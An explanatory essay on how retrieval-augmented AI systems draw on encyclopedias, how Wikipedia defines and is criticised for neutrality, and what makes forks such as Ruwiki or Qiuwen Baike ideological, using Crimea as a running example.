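# Ideologically forked encyclopedias as sources for AI models that answer from retrieved documents

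## How a model answers from retrieved documents

An ideologically forked encyclopedia is a reference work that starts from a copy of another encyclopedia, usually Wikipedia, and changes how it covers contested subjects to fit a political, religious or national outlook. Russia's Ruwiki is an example. Grokipedia, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is similar, but a language model writes its articles. The influence of such a site used to depend on how many people chose to read it. Many AI assistants now look up documents before they answer, so a person can get an encyclopedia's account of an event without opening the encyclopedia.

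A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which hold everything the model can state without outside sources. This store, called parametric memory, stops growing when training ends, and nobody can correct a claim about Crimea, for example, by finding and editing a line in the weights. The model also cannot identify the text from which it learned a fact.

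*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) describes giving a language model a second memory made of ordinary documents, which people can read and edit. The method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches documents relevant to a question and then has the model write an answer from them. Engineers call an answer grounded when it is based on the supplied documents, but a grounded answer can still be false if those documents are false.

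That first system retrieved its documents from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. To show that the retrieved documents determined the answers, Lewis and colleagues asked who held 82 political offices that had changed hands since 2016. The same model named 70% of the 2016 office-holders correctly with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, but only 12% with the 2018 copy.

### From document to answer

The work falls into two phases, one that prepares the documents in advance and one that runs each time somebody asks a question.

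To prepare the documents, the system first splits each article into chunks, because a whole article is too long to compare usefully with a one-line question. Lewis and colleagues used chunks of 100 words, which gave them 21 million chunks. The defaults that OpenAI published for its file search tool are 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or a piece of one), with neighbouring chunks sharing 400. The overlap is there because fixed-length cuts often fall in the middle of a thought, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. On a disputed subject, a claim may land in one chunk and the objection to it in the next, and the system may later fetch only the claim.

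A second neural network, usually much smaller and called the embedding model, then turns each chunk into a list of numbers called a vector or embedding. The small test system in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used 384 numbers per chunk. After training, the embedding model gives texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. The system stores all the vectors in an index.

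The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the system looks for the chunks whose vectors point in the most similar direction. A common measure is cosine similarity. The system multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions have nothing in common.

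In a simplified embedding with three numbers, the first could represent states and borders, the second landscape and travel, and the third Crimea. The individual numbers in a real embedding don't have such clear meanings. The question "Which country does Crimea belong to?" might become (2, 1, 2), a vector of length 3. A passage on Crimea's political status becomes (3, 0, 4) and a passage on its beaches becomes (0, 3, 4), both vectors of length 5.

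- Status passage: (2×3 + 1×0 + 2×4) / (3×5) = 14/15, or 0.93.
- Beach passage: (2×0 + 1×3 + 2×4) / (3×5) = 11/15, or 0.73.

The status passage ranks first. Some systems, including that of Lewis and colleagues, skip the division and compare the raw sums, so the length of a vector also affects the ranking. If the embedding model had given the beach passage the vector (0, 6, 8), its direction and cosine would be unchanged, but its raw sum would be 22 against 14 and it would rank first.

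Neither measure reflects whether a passage is true. Similarity depends on what a passage is about, and "Crimea is part of Ukraine" is about almost exactly the same thing as "Crimea is part of Russia".

Many systems also run an older keyword search, which handles names and numbers better because it matches exact words, and then merge the two lists. A reranker may reorder the candidates with a more careful comparison. The system keeps the top few, from one to about twenty, and discards the rest. If retrieval misses the relevant information, the model can sometimes still answer from parametric memory. In one test, Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the fetched passages contained the answer. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) write in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* that the model "cannot compensate" for such a miss,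 which is right for a company's private files but too strong for general knowledge.

The surviving passages go into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. The prompt also contains instructions, which differ in how far they let the model draw on what it learned in training. Kim, Pasini and Tonella give a template that tells the model to answer using only the context. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, told their models to consider both the documents and their prior knowledge. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, asked for a numbered citation when the document was relevant and an uncited answer from memory when it was not.

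Last, the language model, in this role called the generator, writes the answer. In the 2020 system, one could calculate exactly how much each passage counted. For each passage, the system multiplied the probability that the passage was the right one for the question by the probability that the generator would give a certain answer after reading it, then added up the products. Suppose one passage has a 0.7 probability of being the right one and leads the generator to "Ukraine" with probability 0.9, while for another passage these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. The answer "Ukraine" then gets 0.7×0.9 + 0.3×0.2 = 0.69. Present systems mostly paste all the passages into one prompt, so each passage's contribution can no longer be calculated this way. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) describes the process as an implicit arbitration between the passages and the model's prior knowledge, by an unwritten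 rule that the model learned in training.

The generator writes the citations along with the text, so a citation does not by itself prove that the sentence came from the cited passage.

### Closed corpora and open search

A system's reference corpus is the set of documents it can retrieve from. In a closed corpus, a developer has chosen those documents in advance. OpenAI's *File search* describes a product of this kind, in which the developer uploads files and the model decides when to search them. A school authority or a ministry could use such a tool to build an assistant that consults only one encyclopedia.

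In open search, the system sends a query to a web search engine, and the corpus is whatever that engine has indexed and ranks highly at the time. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a current example. Claude decides whether to search. If it does, it reads the results, may search again, and gives a cited answer. It tends to search for recent or changing information and to answer directly on established facts, though a developer's instructions can make it search more or less often. It could plausibly do either for a question about a long-running territorial dispute, and if it answers directly, the user gets an answer from parametric memory with no source.

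Search results depend on the wording of the query. A search for "annexation of Crimea" would return rather different pages from one for "reunification of Crimea with Russia". The wording is often not the user's own. OpenAI's tool rewrites questions before it searches, and in what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model writes each query and decides when to stop searching.

Filters blur the distinction between open search and a closed corpus. Anthropic lets developers supply a list of allowed or blocked web domains, and an allowed list with a single entry turns open search into a closed corpus of one website. Filters also work inside a private index. Yang and colleagues kept 182,546 documents in one store, including accurate documents and deliberately corrupted versions, and tagged each one. A filter applied at query time determined which kind the model read. Someone who saw only the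 answers could not have told that a filter existed.

### Why encyclopedias suit the method

Retrieval works best with text that covers many subjects in a uniform layout, and encyclopedias contain a lot of it. Li and colleagues needed passages on 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. They took them all from Wikipedia and split the articles into chunks simply at the blank lines between paragraphs. Encyclopedic sentences are also short and factual, which makes them easy to match with a question and restate in an answer. Wikipedia's text is also free, and its licence lets anyone copy, alter and reuse it if they give credit.

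Developers also use Wikipedia out of habit. Tang and colleagues report that the most widely used tests of RAG pair short factual questions with Wikipedia as the corpus, so developers have measured and tuned much of the technology on it. Li and colleagues also chose Wikipedia because it requires articles to keep a neutral point of view, although they warned that independently written language editions may not all meet that standard. Lewis and colleagues had cautioned in 2020 that no external source, including Wikipedia, would ever be wholly factual or free of bias.

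A fork keeps nearly all of these advantages. The licence that lets a developer index Wikipedia also lets a publisher copy and rewrite it, and the copy keeps Wikipedia's breadth, layout and tone. A pipeline built for Wikipedia will run on the fork without changes to the code.

### Where someone chooses

Tang and colleagues call every step of the chain a design decision. The table sets out the decisions that bear on a contested question.

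| Choice | Who usually makes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to search | The model, within the developer's instructions | Whether documents play any part |
| Corpus | The developer, or the search engine's operator | Which accounts the system can find |
| Filters | The developer | Which of those accounts stay in play |
| Chunking | The developer, or a vendor's default | Whether a claim and its qualification stay together |
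| Embedding model | The developer, or a vendor's default | Which passages count as close to the question |
| Ranking and cut-off | The developer, or a vendor's default | Which passages the model reads, and in what order |
| Prompt | The developer | How far the passages bind the answer |
| Generator | The developer picks it; its maker trained it | How the passages and the weights combine |

Experiments have measured how the choice of corpus affects answers. More technical choices, such as the embedding model, matter too. Li and colleagues ran the same questions through two embedding models and retrieved 1,885 English documents with one and 1,102 with the other. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) retrained an embedding model in steps so that it retrieved a growing number of conservative passages, or of passages about women. The slant of the answers changed linearly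 with the slant of the retrieved passages, though less steeply for politics than for gender. An embedding model with 109 million parameters could offset the leaning of a generator with 405 billion.

The order of the retrieved documents also affects the answer. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) controlled how likely a left-leaning or right-leaning document was to appear at each rank, and did the same for documents about men and women. A weighted sum over the ranks approximated the slant of the output, with weights that differed from model to model. The formula held up on unseen arrangements in 17 of 24 settings. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) found that every model tested, whatever its size, showed more gender bias when given stereotyped documents.

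None of this has to be intentional. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes how developers can set the balance between matching by meaning and matching by keywords, and the minimum score a passage needs. They can also set the ranker to "auto", which lets OpenAI choose it. A developer who accepts the defaults still makes the choices in the table or leaves them to a vendor.

### One question, three corpora

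The corpora, passages and scores in the following illustration are invented, and only the dispute is real. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and has controlled it since, but *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) describes the peninsula as internationally considered part of Ukraine. The United Nations General Assembly resolution quoted in *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) states that the 2014 referendum has no validity. The second corpus uses the vocabulary of Russian state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that these outlets write of "reunification", while Ukrainian state media write of an "illegitimate annexation".

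Each corpus contains the beach passage from the earlier calculation, which scored 0.73, and one passage on Crimea's status. The question is again "Which country does Crimea belong to?", and its vector is (2, 1, 2). The system keeps one passage and tells the model to answer only from it.

| Corpus | Status passage | Vector | Score | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Most states recognise Crimea as part of Ukraine. Russia annexed it in 2014 and controls it." | (3, 0, 4) | 0.93 | Ukraine, though Russia controls it |
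| B | "Crimea is a republic of the Russian Federation. It reunited with Russia in 2014 after a referendum." | (4, 0, 3) | 0.93 | Russia |
| C | "Russia and Ukraine both claim Crimea. Russia has administered it since 2014." | (6, 2, 9) | 0.97 | Disputed; Russia administers it |

In each corpus, the passage about status ranks well above the one about beaches, the model's answer restates it, and the citation leads to a page that contains the statement, so every component has worked as designed. Both sentences in Corpus C are true, but the corpus leaves out how other states regard the annexation, and so supports an answer in which the two claims look evenly matched.

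If the system searches all three corpora together, it ranks the passage from C first, with a score of 0.97, only because that passage's vector is nearest the question's. If it retrieves three passages instead of one, the model has to reconcile them. If the system searches only corpus B but the prompt allows the model to use prior knowledge, the model may or may not add that most states do not recognise the annexation, depending on what it learned in training.

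Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, favoured Russia when asked about Crimea without retrieval. When given Wikipedia passages, most of which leaned towards Ukraine's position, it favoured Ukraine instead.

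## What neutrality means at Wikipedia, and who disputes it

Most of the Wikipedia passages that changed GPT-4o-mini's answers leaned towards Ukraine's position on Crimea. An editor could still defend them as neutral, because Wikipedia's neutrality policy does not define neutrality as the midpoint between the parties to a dispute.

Under that policy, called neutral point of view (NPOV), articles must cover every significant view that reliable sources have published on a subject, and must do so "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Editors must attribute opinions to the people who hold them, state undisputed facts plainly, and avoid presenting seriously contested claims as facts. They cannot agree among themselves to set the policy aside. Two related rules are verifiability, which requires article content to come from published, reliable sources, and "no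 original research", which bars editors from adding their own analysis.

Under NPOV's due weight rule, each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of its popularity among editors or the public. Views held by only a tiny minority are left out, except in articles about those views.

### Due weight and equal space

An example about Crimea, with invented numbers, can show the difference. Suppose editors have 400 words for the peninsula's legal status and have found 40 publications that discuss it. Thirty treat Crimea as Ukrainian territory that Russia annexed. The other ten, all Russian state outlets, treat it as Russian territory that rejoined Russia in 2014.

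- Equal space gives each view 200 words.
- Due weight gives the Ukrainian view 300 words and the Russian view 100, if editors accept all 40 publications as reliable.
- If editors reject the ten state outlets, the Russian view has no share of its own. It appears only where the other 30 publications report it, as the position of the Russian government.

Real editors don't allocate words by formula, and the policy also covers placement, level of detail and images. But in this example, a ruling on ten sources shifts a quarter of the text before anyone starts writing. People argue over such rulings. Renée DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, recalls in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that the commentator Tucker Carlson thought it odd that Wikipedia did not treat Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, as reliable.

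Neutrality in this sense differs from accuracy. The invented Corpus C contained nothing false, but its choice of facts made it slanted, which is called informational bias. The policy can also exclude true statements. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales wrote in 2003 that a view held by an extremely small minority does not belong in Wikipedia even if someone can prove it.

Neutrality also differs from balance. Editors are supposed to set two views side by side only when reputable sources disagree and are about equally prominent. An article that gave a Holocaust historian and a Holocaust denier one sentence each would be balanced, but it would badly mislead readers.

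Every article frames its subject, because somebody has to choose a title, an order and a starting assumption. Neutrality at Wikipedia allows for this. The policy permits "Boston Massacre" as a title because English-language sources commonly use the name, although it implies a judgement about the event. There may be no noun for what happened in Crimea in 2014 that both the Russian and Ukrainian governments would accept.

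An older definition of neutrality is still in use. Wikipedia's original neutral point of view policy sought wording on which "both supporters and opponents can agree", or at least the reasonable people among them. An article can give views due weight and still fail this test if one side distrusts the sources. A reader who thinks most newspapers are partisan has no reason to accept an article as neutral just because it covers views in proportion to their coverage in newspapers.

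### How editors rate sources

Wikipedia editors debate the reliability of individual outlets on a public noticeboard, and since 2018 they have summarised the results in the perennial sources list. The list sorts outlets into "generally reliable", "no consensus" and "generally unreliable", with "deprecated" and "blacklisted" as harsher categories. For example, AllSides, a company that rates the political bias of news media, is listed as "no consensus" because editors disagreed about it in a 2022 discussion. Some pointed out that reliable sources cite its ratings, and others objected that its method relies partly on users' opinions.

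Wikipedia's list of source ratings is officially only a guide. The Wikipedia article *Perennial sources list* describes it as neither a list of pre-approved sources nor a list of banned ones. The list's own page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, refers editors to the discussions behind each rating and adds that a generally unreliable outlet may still be useful in some contexts.

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) measured how closely English Wikipedia follows its list of rated sources, using a large set of mostly popular articles. Generally reliable outlets supplied 12.7% of citations, generally unreliable ones 2.9% and blacklisted ones 0.04%. About one article in five cited at least one generally unreliable outlet, so the list does not work as a ban on those outlets. It covers only 880 web domains, and most citations go to sources it does not rate. It probably has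 the most influence on articles about recent politics, which depend on news reports.

### The critics' case

Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales in 2001, published nine proposals for reform in 2025. In *Abolish source blacklists*, he argues that editors treat Wikipedia's list of source ratings as policy while denying that it is, and that the ratings are partisan. The New York Times, CNN, MSNBC and the left-wing magazine Mother Jones count as generally reliable. Much of Fox News and all of the New York Post count as generally unreliable, and Breitbart, the Daily Caller and The Epoch Times are deprecated.

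Sanger's best argument is that when only disfavoured outlets report a true story, such ratings lead Wikipedia to omit it or dismiss it as fringe until an approved outlet takes it up. His examples are the contents of Hunter Biden's laptop and the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. The ratings also reinforce themselves, because conservative editors who cannot use the sources they trust leave, and the remaining editors decide the next rating. Ashley Rindsberg's *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* (2024) describes the result as "a wrapper for mainstream media reporting".

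Sanger proposes dropping the list, allowing citations from a much wider range of outlets, and naming the source of every controversial claim. Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses* also proposes allowing several Wikipedia articles on the same subject, each of which would declare its framework and aim to be neutral within it. Sanger thinks a single article now always reflects one outlook, "globalist, academic, secular, and progressive". In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger adds that articles should not take sides on divisive questions, even where one side dominates academia or the mainstream media.

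Allowing competing articles would reverse a current NPOV rule, which forbids editors to start a second article on a subject to escape the consensus on the first. Competing articles would also suit retrieval systems poorly. A human reader would see the framework declared at the top of the page, but a system that fetches a 100-word chunk from the middle could easily miss it.

*Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022) found a moderate but significant liberal bias in Wikipedia's choice of news outlets, using a dataset of nearly 30 million citations. PsyPost's *Wikipedia's news sources show a moderate liberal leaning* explains that each outlet's political score came from the stated politics of its Facebook audience, not from the outlet's content. An outlet with liberal readers may still report accurately, and its audience can change without any change in its reporting.

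Critics of Wikipedia's article text most often cite *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado searched an October 2022 copy of English Wikipedia for every paragraph that mentioned any of 1,628 political terms, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and media organisations. He then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to label how up to 200 paragraphs per term treated the person or organisation, as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). This produced 175,205 labels, including those for a small set of control terms, and each term's score was the average of its labels.

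Rozado found a mild to moderate tendency in Wikipedia to write more negatively about figures on the right. It appeared for US presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and news organisations, and for Western prime ministers. The difference was negligible for British members of parliament, and there was none for American think tanks. Rozado also found mild to moderate agreement between Wikipedia's associations of names with positive or negative words and those in one of OpenAI's embedding models, the type of model that ranks passages for retrieval. AllSides reports a further analysis in which Rozado found more mentions of right-wing than of left-wing extremism, but a less clear pattern for similar terms.

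The sentiment study did not measure how negative a fair article on each person would be, and its size doesn't make up for that. A fair article about a politician with a criminal conviction, for example, will contain negative sentences. Because right-wing figures might make angrier statements, which articles then report, Rozado told GPT-3.5 to judge how the text treats the person. That instruction cannot separate a hostile text from an accurate account of bad conduct. The labels might also have a political lean, since GPT-3.5 came from the company whose embeddings showed the same associations. Rozado checked the model on 24 terms with obvious connotations, such as "compassion" and "disease", but this would not reveal a political lean.

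The inquiry by Republicans in the US House of Representatives concerns manipulation more than left-right bias. On 27 August 2025, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, and Nancy Mace, a subcommittee chairwoman, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia (House Oversight Committee, 2025). They cited a report by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights group, on anti-Israel and antisemitic editing, and one by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, on pro-Kremlin editing. Their six requests included any analysis of coordinated editing by governments or from within universities, the policies on neutrality, and the records of the Arbitration Committee, a panel that rules on editors' conduct. They also included identifying details, such as names and IP addresses, of editors the panel had dealt with. The letter opened an investigation and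 contains no findings by the committee itself.

Complaints about Wikipedia's coverage of Israel go back further. The Jerusalem Post (2025) cited its own 2024 report that a user with strongly anti-Zionist views was helping to edit the article on Zionism. An editor's opinions are a reason to look at the edits, but they don't prove that the article is slanted, since NPOV assumes that editors have opinions.

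These critics do not all want the same changes. The Wikipedia Flood (2025), a blog that considers the coverage of Israel badly biased, opposes both of Sanger's main proposals, competing articles and an end to blacklists. It predicts that the same editors would write the competing articles just as badly, and that ending blacklists would fill articles on the conflict with material from blogs, YouTube and the pro-Hezbollah channel Al Mayadeen. Rozado mentions reports of bias against left-of-centre politicians, and other researchers have found that subjects traditionally associated with women get shallower treatment. Criticism from every side does not show that Wikipedia is about right, because it could lean left on American politics and also be unfair to Israel.

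### The replies

*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) is the most careful comparison of Wikipedia with another encyclopedia. Greenstein and Zhu matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with expert-written articles on the same subjects in Encyclopædia Britannica, using the versions from 8 June 2012. To measure slant, they searched for 1,000 phrases that members of one party in Congress use more than members of the other, such as "death tax" for the estate tax. An article's score is negative if its vocabulary is closer to the Democrats' and positive if it is closer to the Republicans'. Bias is the absolute value of the score, so articles with opposite slants don't cancel out.

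Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned towards Democratic vocabulary, Wikipedia more strongly, with average slants of −0.06 and −0.02 respectively. Wikipedia's average bias was 0.14, twice Britannica's 0.07. The difference in slant was largest in articles on corporations and government, and was not statistically significant in most categories. On immigration, Wikipedia was slightly closer to Republican vocabulary than Britannica was.

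Much of the difference came from length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words against Britannica's 1,778, and longer articles have more room for partisan phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was no more biased than Britannica and by some measures slightly less. Bias per word may matter more for retrieval than bias per article, because a system that retrieves fixed-size chunks does not retrieve more text when the article is longer.

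Greenstein and Zhu also found that heavily revised articles were less biased, but the effect was small. Doubling the number of revisions lowered bias by about 0.01, while doubling an article's length raised it by about 0.02. The average article had been revised 1,924 times and was still biased.

Some evidence suggests that Wikipedia improved as it grew. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, which covers earlier work by the same two economists, reports that the average slant of about 70,000 articles on US politics moved towards zero over the years. Revision contributed only slightly. The main cause was that newer articles, which were less slanted or slanted the other way, came to outnumber the older ones. This is less reassuring for an AI system that retrieves passages from individual articles, because the average can be near zero even when an article on one subject leans left and an article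 on another leans right.

Rozado acknowledges research that found Wikipedia about as accurate as Britannica. That is evidence against the charge that Wikipedia is inaccurate, but an article made up of accurate statements can still be one-sided.

DiResta defends Wikipedia's procedure. The rules on sources are public, volunteers argue over them in the open, and anyone who accepts the commitment to neutrality and brings good citations can take part. In DiResta's view, the campaign against the source list comes largely from people whose claims about vaccines or the 2020 election have failed every serious check, and who now want to change what counts as a serious check. This may be true of some critics, but it doesn't answer Sanger's point about who is left to take part. An open procedure can still produce lopsided rulings if most people on one side have left.

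The Wikimedia Foundation has not denied that editors misbehave. Its general counsel, Stephen LaPorte, wrote to members of Congress in May 2025, and Comer and Mace cited that letter as an acknowledgement that the Foundation had acted on misconduct by volunteers. Because this answer concerns rule-breaking, it would not satisfy critics who think the rules on sources make Wikipedia slanted even when everybody follows them.

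### Would a rival that leans less be a correction?

People who promote alternatives to Wikipedia often argue that Wikipedia is biased in one direction, so a less biased rival corrects for this. This argument depends on four premises.

1. Wikipedia leans left.
2. The lean is a fault, and does not simply follow from the facts.
3. The rival leans less.
4. The rival is at least as good in other respects, such as accuracy.

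Decent evidence supports the claim that the English Wikipedia leans modestly left on American politics. Rozado, Greenstein and Zhu, and the study of news citations all found this lean using quite different methods. A newer audit, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), narrows the claim. It had four language models rate articles on 1,394 members of government from around the world, on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). Wikipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians whose parties supported gay rights or immigration, but the effects were small, at 0.077 and 0.036 points for a typical difference between parties (one standard deviation). A party's position on economics made no significant difference.

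Establishing whether the lean is a fault is much harder, and none of these studies was designed to do it. Greenstein and Zhu say they compared two encyclopedias because they had no way to identify the truth on contested subjects. They set zero slant at the midpoint between the vocabularies of two American parties, which does not show what an article on Crimea or vaccines should contain. Sanger's examples are better evidence because they concern particular stories that Wikipedia allegedly suppressed or delayed. But Sanger does not count how many false stories the same ratings kept out, so the examples cannot show that the list does more harm than good.

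Whether a rival leans less than Wikipedia has to be measured separately. A publisher who sets out to correct a left-wing lean may produce a larger right-wing one. All four models that Vlahos and colleagues used, including the one that writes Grokipedia, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. A single left-right score can also mislead, because a rival might use more even-handed language about US senators while leaving the complaints over Zionism unaddressed or making them worse.

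The last premise, about quality in other respects, is the easiest to forget. Greenstein and Zhu's method would give a perfect neutrality score to an article full of invented dates if it avoided partisan phrases. A publisher can also reduce its measured lean by accepting weak sources from the other side.

Kim, Springer and colleagues found that the slant of answers follows the slant of the retrieved passages, so opposite leanings could partly offset each other. A defender of the rival might reasonably argue that it therefore need not be neutral if a system reads it alongside Wikipedia. But this argument doesn't support replacing Wikipedia with the rival, because the system would then get only the rival's slant. Mixing sources also cannot repair factual errors. If one source has a wrong date and the other a wrong name, a model that reads both may repeat both errors.

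### The yardstick problem

Researchers who compare a rival with Wikipedia often start with citations, which are convenient to grade using Wikipedia's perennial sources list. Triedman and Mantzarlis did this and found that Grokipedia cites a larger share of poorly rated outlets than Wikipedia does. This will not persuade a critic like Sanger, because Wikipedia's editors wrote the ratings and try to follow them, so Wikipedia was likely to score better than a rival founded on the belief that the ratings are biased. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which the paper discloses.

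Triedman and Mantzarlis saw the difficulty and added a second set of grades from outside Wikipedia, which gave much the same result. These grades came from a 2023 paper by Lin, Lasser and colleagues. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* combined six sets of expert ratings into one score for each of 11,520 web domains, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and estimated missing ratings statistically. The six sets mostly agreed on which outlets were better, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

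| Outlet | Wikipedia's rating, as Sanger reports it | Combined score from Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Generally reliable | 0.86 |
| Washington Post | Generally reliable | 0.82 |
| MSNBC | Generally reliable | 0.59 |
| Fox News | Much of it generally unreliable | 0.53 |
| Daily Caller | Deprecated | 0.47 |
| Breitbart | Deprecated | 0.30 |

The outside experts ranked these six outlets in an order that fits Wikipedia's ratings, which counts against the charge that the list is purely political. The left-wing site Daily Kos scored 0.41, below the right-wing Daily Caller. But the scores do not support the sharp line between MSNBC and Fox News, which are 0.06 apart, while MSNBC is 0.23 below the Washington Post. Sanger has a case on that narrower point, although a website's average score hides the difference between its news reports and its talk shows.

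The six outside sets of ratings are also less independent than they appear. The Iffy index lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check, another of the six, had already marked as low in credibility. A third set combines lists from various media and fact-checking organisations. Two used fact-checkers from the same international network. Nearly all apply professional standards of journalism, such as accuracy and transparency, which are close to those of Wikipedia's editors. Lin and colleagues warn that a bias common to all the sets would remain in the combined score. Other collections draw on Wikipedia directly. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* uses Wikipedia's discussions of reliability as an input, so agreement with Wikipedia is partly built in.

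Ad Fontes Media has done the most to address the charge of partisanship. At least three analysts rate each article, with left, right and centre views equally represented. It still scores the New York Times (0.81) above Fox News (0.61) and Breitbart (0.51). Professional fact-checkers ranked the three outlets in the same order but with wider gaps, at 1.00, 0.48 and 0.18.

Researchers can judge the text itself instead of using source ratings, as Vlahos and colleagues did, but they still need a standard of neutrality, and that standard may still come from Wikipedia. Their instructions to the four models defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does. When they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same and 94% kept the same direction, so the wording of the instructions did not produce the result. But the models may have learned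 their idea of an encyclopedic tone from Wikipedia, since developers commonly train language models on it, and removing a definition from the prompt would not undo that. The models also varied widely in strictness, with Claude rating 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. Nobody has yet compared their ratings with those of human readers.

Checking individual statements against court records, election returns and other primary evidence would depend least on anyone's opinion of a newspaper. Lin and colleagues point out that professionally checking every item is too slow and expensive at scale, which is why researchers rate whole websites. Such checks would also miss important omissions, because they would settle only whether the statements in an article are true.

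## What makes an encyclopedia an ideological fork

Omissions are easiest to find in an encyclopedia that began as a copy, because anyone can compare it with the original and see what its editors removed. Such an encyclopedia is a content fork, meaning that its publisher copies another encyclopedia's text and develops it independently. A copy left unchanged is a mirror. The term "fork" comes from software, where a program built from copied code starts out like the original and diverges as its programmers change it.

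### The right to fork

Wikipedia began under the GNU Free Documentation License and now mainly uses a Creative Commons licence with similar terms. Anyone may publish or sell a changed version if they credit Wikipedia and release their version under the same terms. They also have to disclose that they changed the text, but they don't have to list the changes.

Free software programmers call the freedom to leave a project and take the work with them the "right to fork". It protects contributors from whoever owns the servers. *‘Good luck with your WikiPAIDia’* (Enyedy and Tkacz, 2011) describes how contributors to the Spanish Wikipedia used this right in 2002. Wales's company, Bomis, then owned Wikipedia's servers and web addresses. Sanger, a Bomis employee, had remarked that the company might soon sell advertising on the site, and the Spanish contributors, led by Edgar Enyedy, left to found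 Enciclopedia Libre.

The licence allowed the group to take Wikipedia's articles, but the downloadable database was out of date, so they copied the articles one at a time to a server at the University of Seville. Enyedy, who took part in the departure, believes it pushed Wales to rule out advertising, set up a foundation and keep the database current. If so, a protest over control made later forks easier. When Ruwiki's founders copied the Russian Wikipedia two decades later, they took all 1.9 million articles.

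### Three tests

An ideological fork is one that meets all of these conditions:

- **Copying:** it started from another encyclopedia's text and now develops under separate control.
- **Concentration:** its changes fall mainly on contested subjects.
- **Outlook:** the changes serve a political, religious or national outlook, which the publisher has either stated or made evident through the edits.

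The concentration test compares the share of contested articles that a fork's editors changed with the share of other articles they changed. Suppose a fork has 1,000 articles, of which 50 cover the contested topics of war, government and sexuality. Its editors change 40 of those 50, and 95 of the other 950. Most of the changed articles are uncontroversial, but the editors have changed 80% of the contested articles and only 10% of the rest.

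"Contested" has to mean that a government or a sizeable group of people disputes the usual account, even if experts do not. Otherwise a fork that rewrote its articles on evolution would not count as ideological, because biologists agree that evolution happened.

The outlook test is easy to apply when a publisher has a manifesto, but some don't. Kyiv Post reports that Vladimir Medeyko, Ruwiki's founder, gave "the issue of credibility", the rise of AI and Wikipedia's "controversial reputation in Russia" as reasons for creating it. Medeyko has also said that Ruwiki will be neutral and obey Russian law. That law punishes "fake" reports about the army, so obeying it is a political commitment, but one has to look at the edits to see how far it goes.

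None of the three tests measures quality. A fork that removed a real slant from Wikipedia's political articles could pass all three, though its publisher would probably object to being called an ideological fork.

### The tests applied

| Encyclopedia | Launched | Owner or founder | Declared aim | Ideological fork? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enciclopedia Libre | February 2002 | Former Spanish Wikipedia contributors; University of Seville as host | A Spanish encyclopedia free of advertising and outside control | No: fails concentration and outlook |
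| Baidu Baike | April 2006 | Baidu | A Chinese product in place of Wikipedia | No: fails copying |
| Conservapedia | November 2006 | Andrew Schlafly | To counter liberal bias in Wikipedia | No: fails copying |
| Hamichlol | January 2015 | Institute for Literacy and Proper Knowledge | Jewish and general knowledge in "clean language" | Yes |
| Runiversalis | August 2022 | Former Wikipedia editors, by their own account | "Common sense", Russian law and traditional values | Yes, on limited evidence |
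| Qiuwen Baike | June 2023 | Wuxi Gongbi Quanshu Technology | An objective view "based on Chinese values" | Yes |
| Ruwiki | June 2023 | A Russian non-profit led by Medeyko | Neutrality within Russian law | Yes |
| BaiduWiki | January 2026 | Baidu | To explain Chinese culture to foreign readers | No: fails copying |

Enciclopedia Libre passes only the copying test. Its founders had cultural complaints, and Enyedy felt an "American shadow" over the Spanish edition, whose index and treatment of history seemed foreign to Spanish readers. But Enyedy describes wanting original articles and control of the site, not trying to rewrite disputed subjects. The site also let contributors offer personal interpretations and opposing views, which is nearly the opposite of enforcing an outlook.

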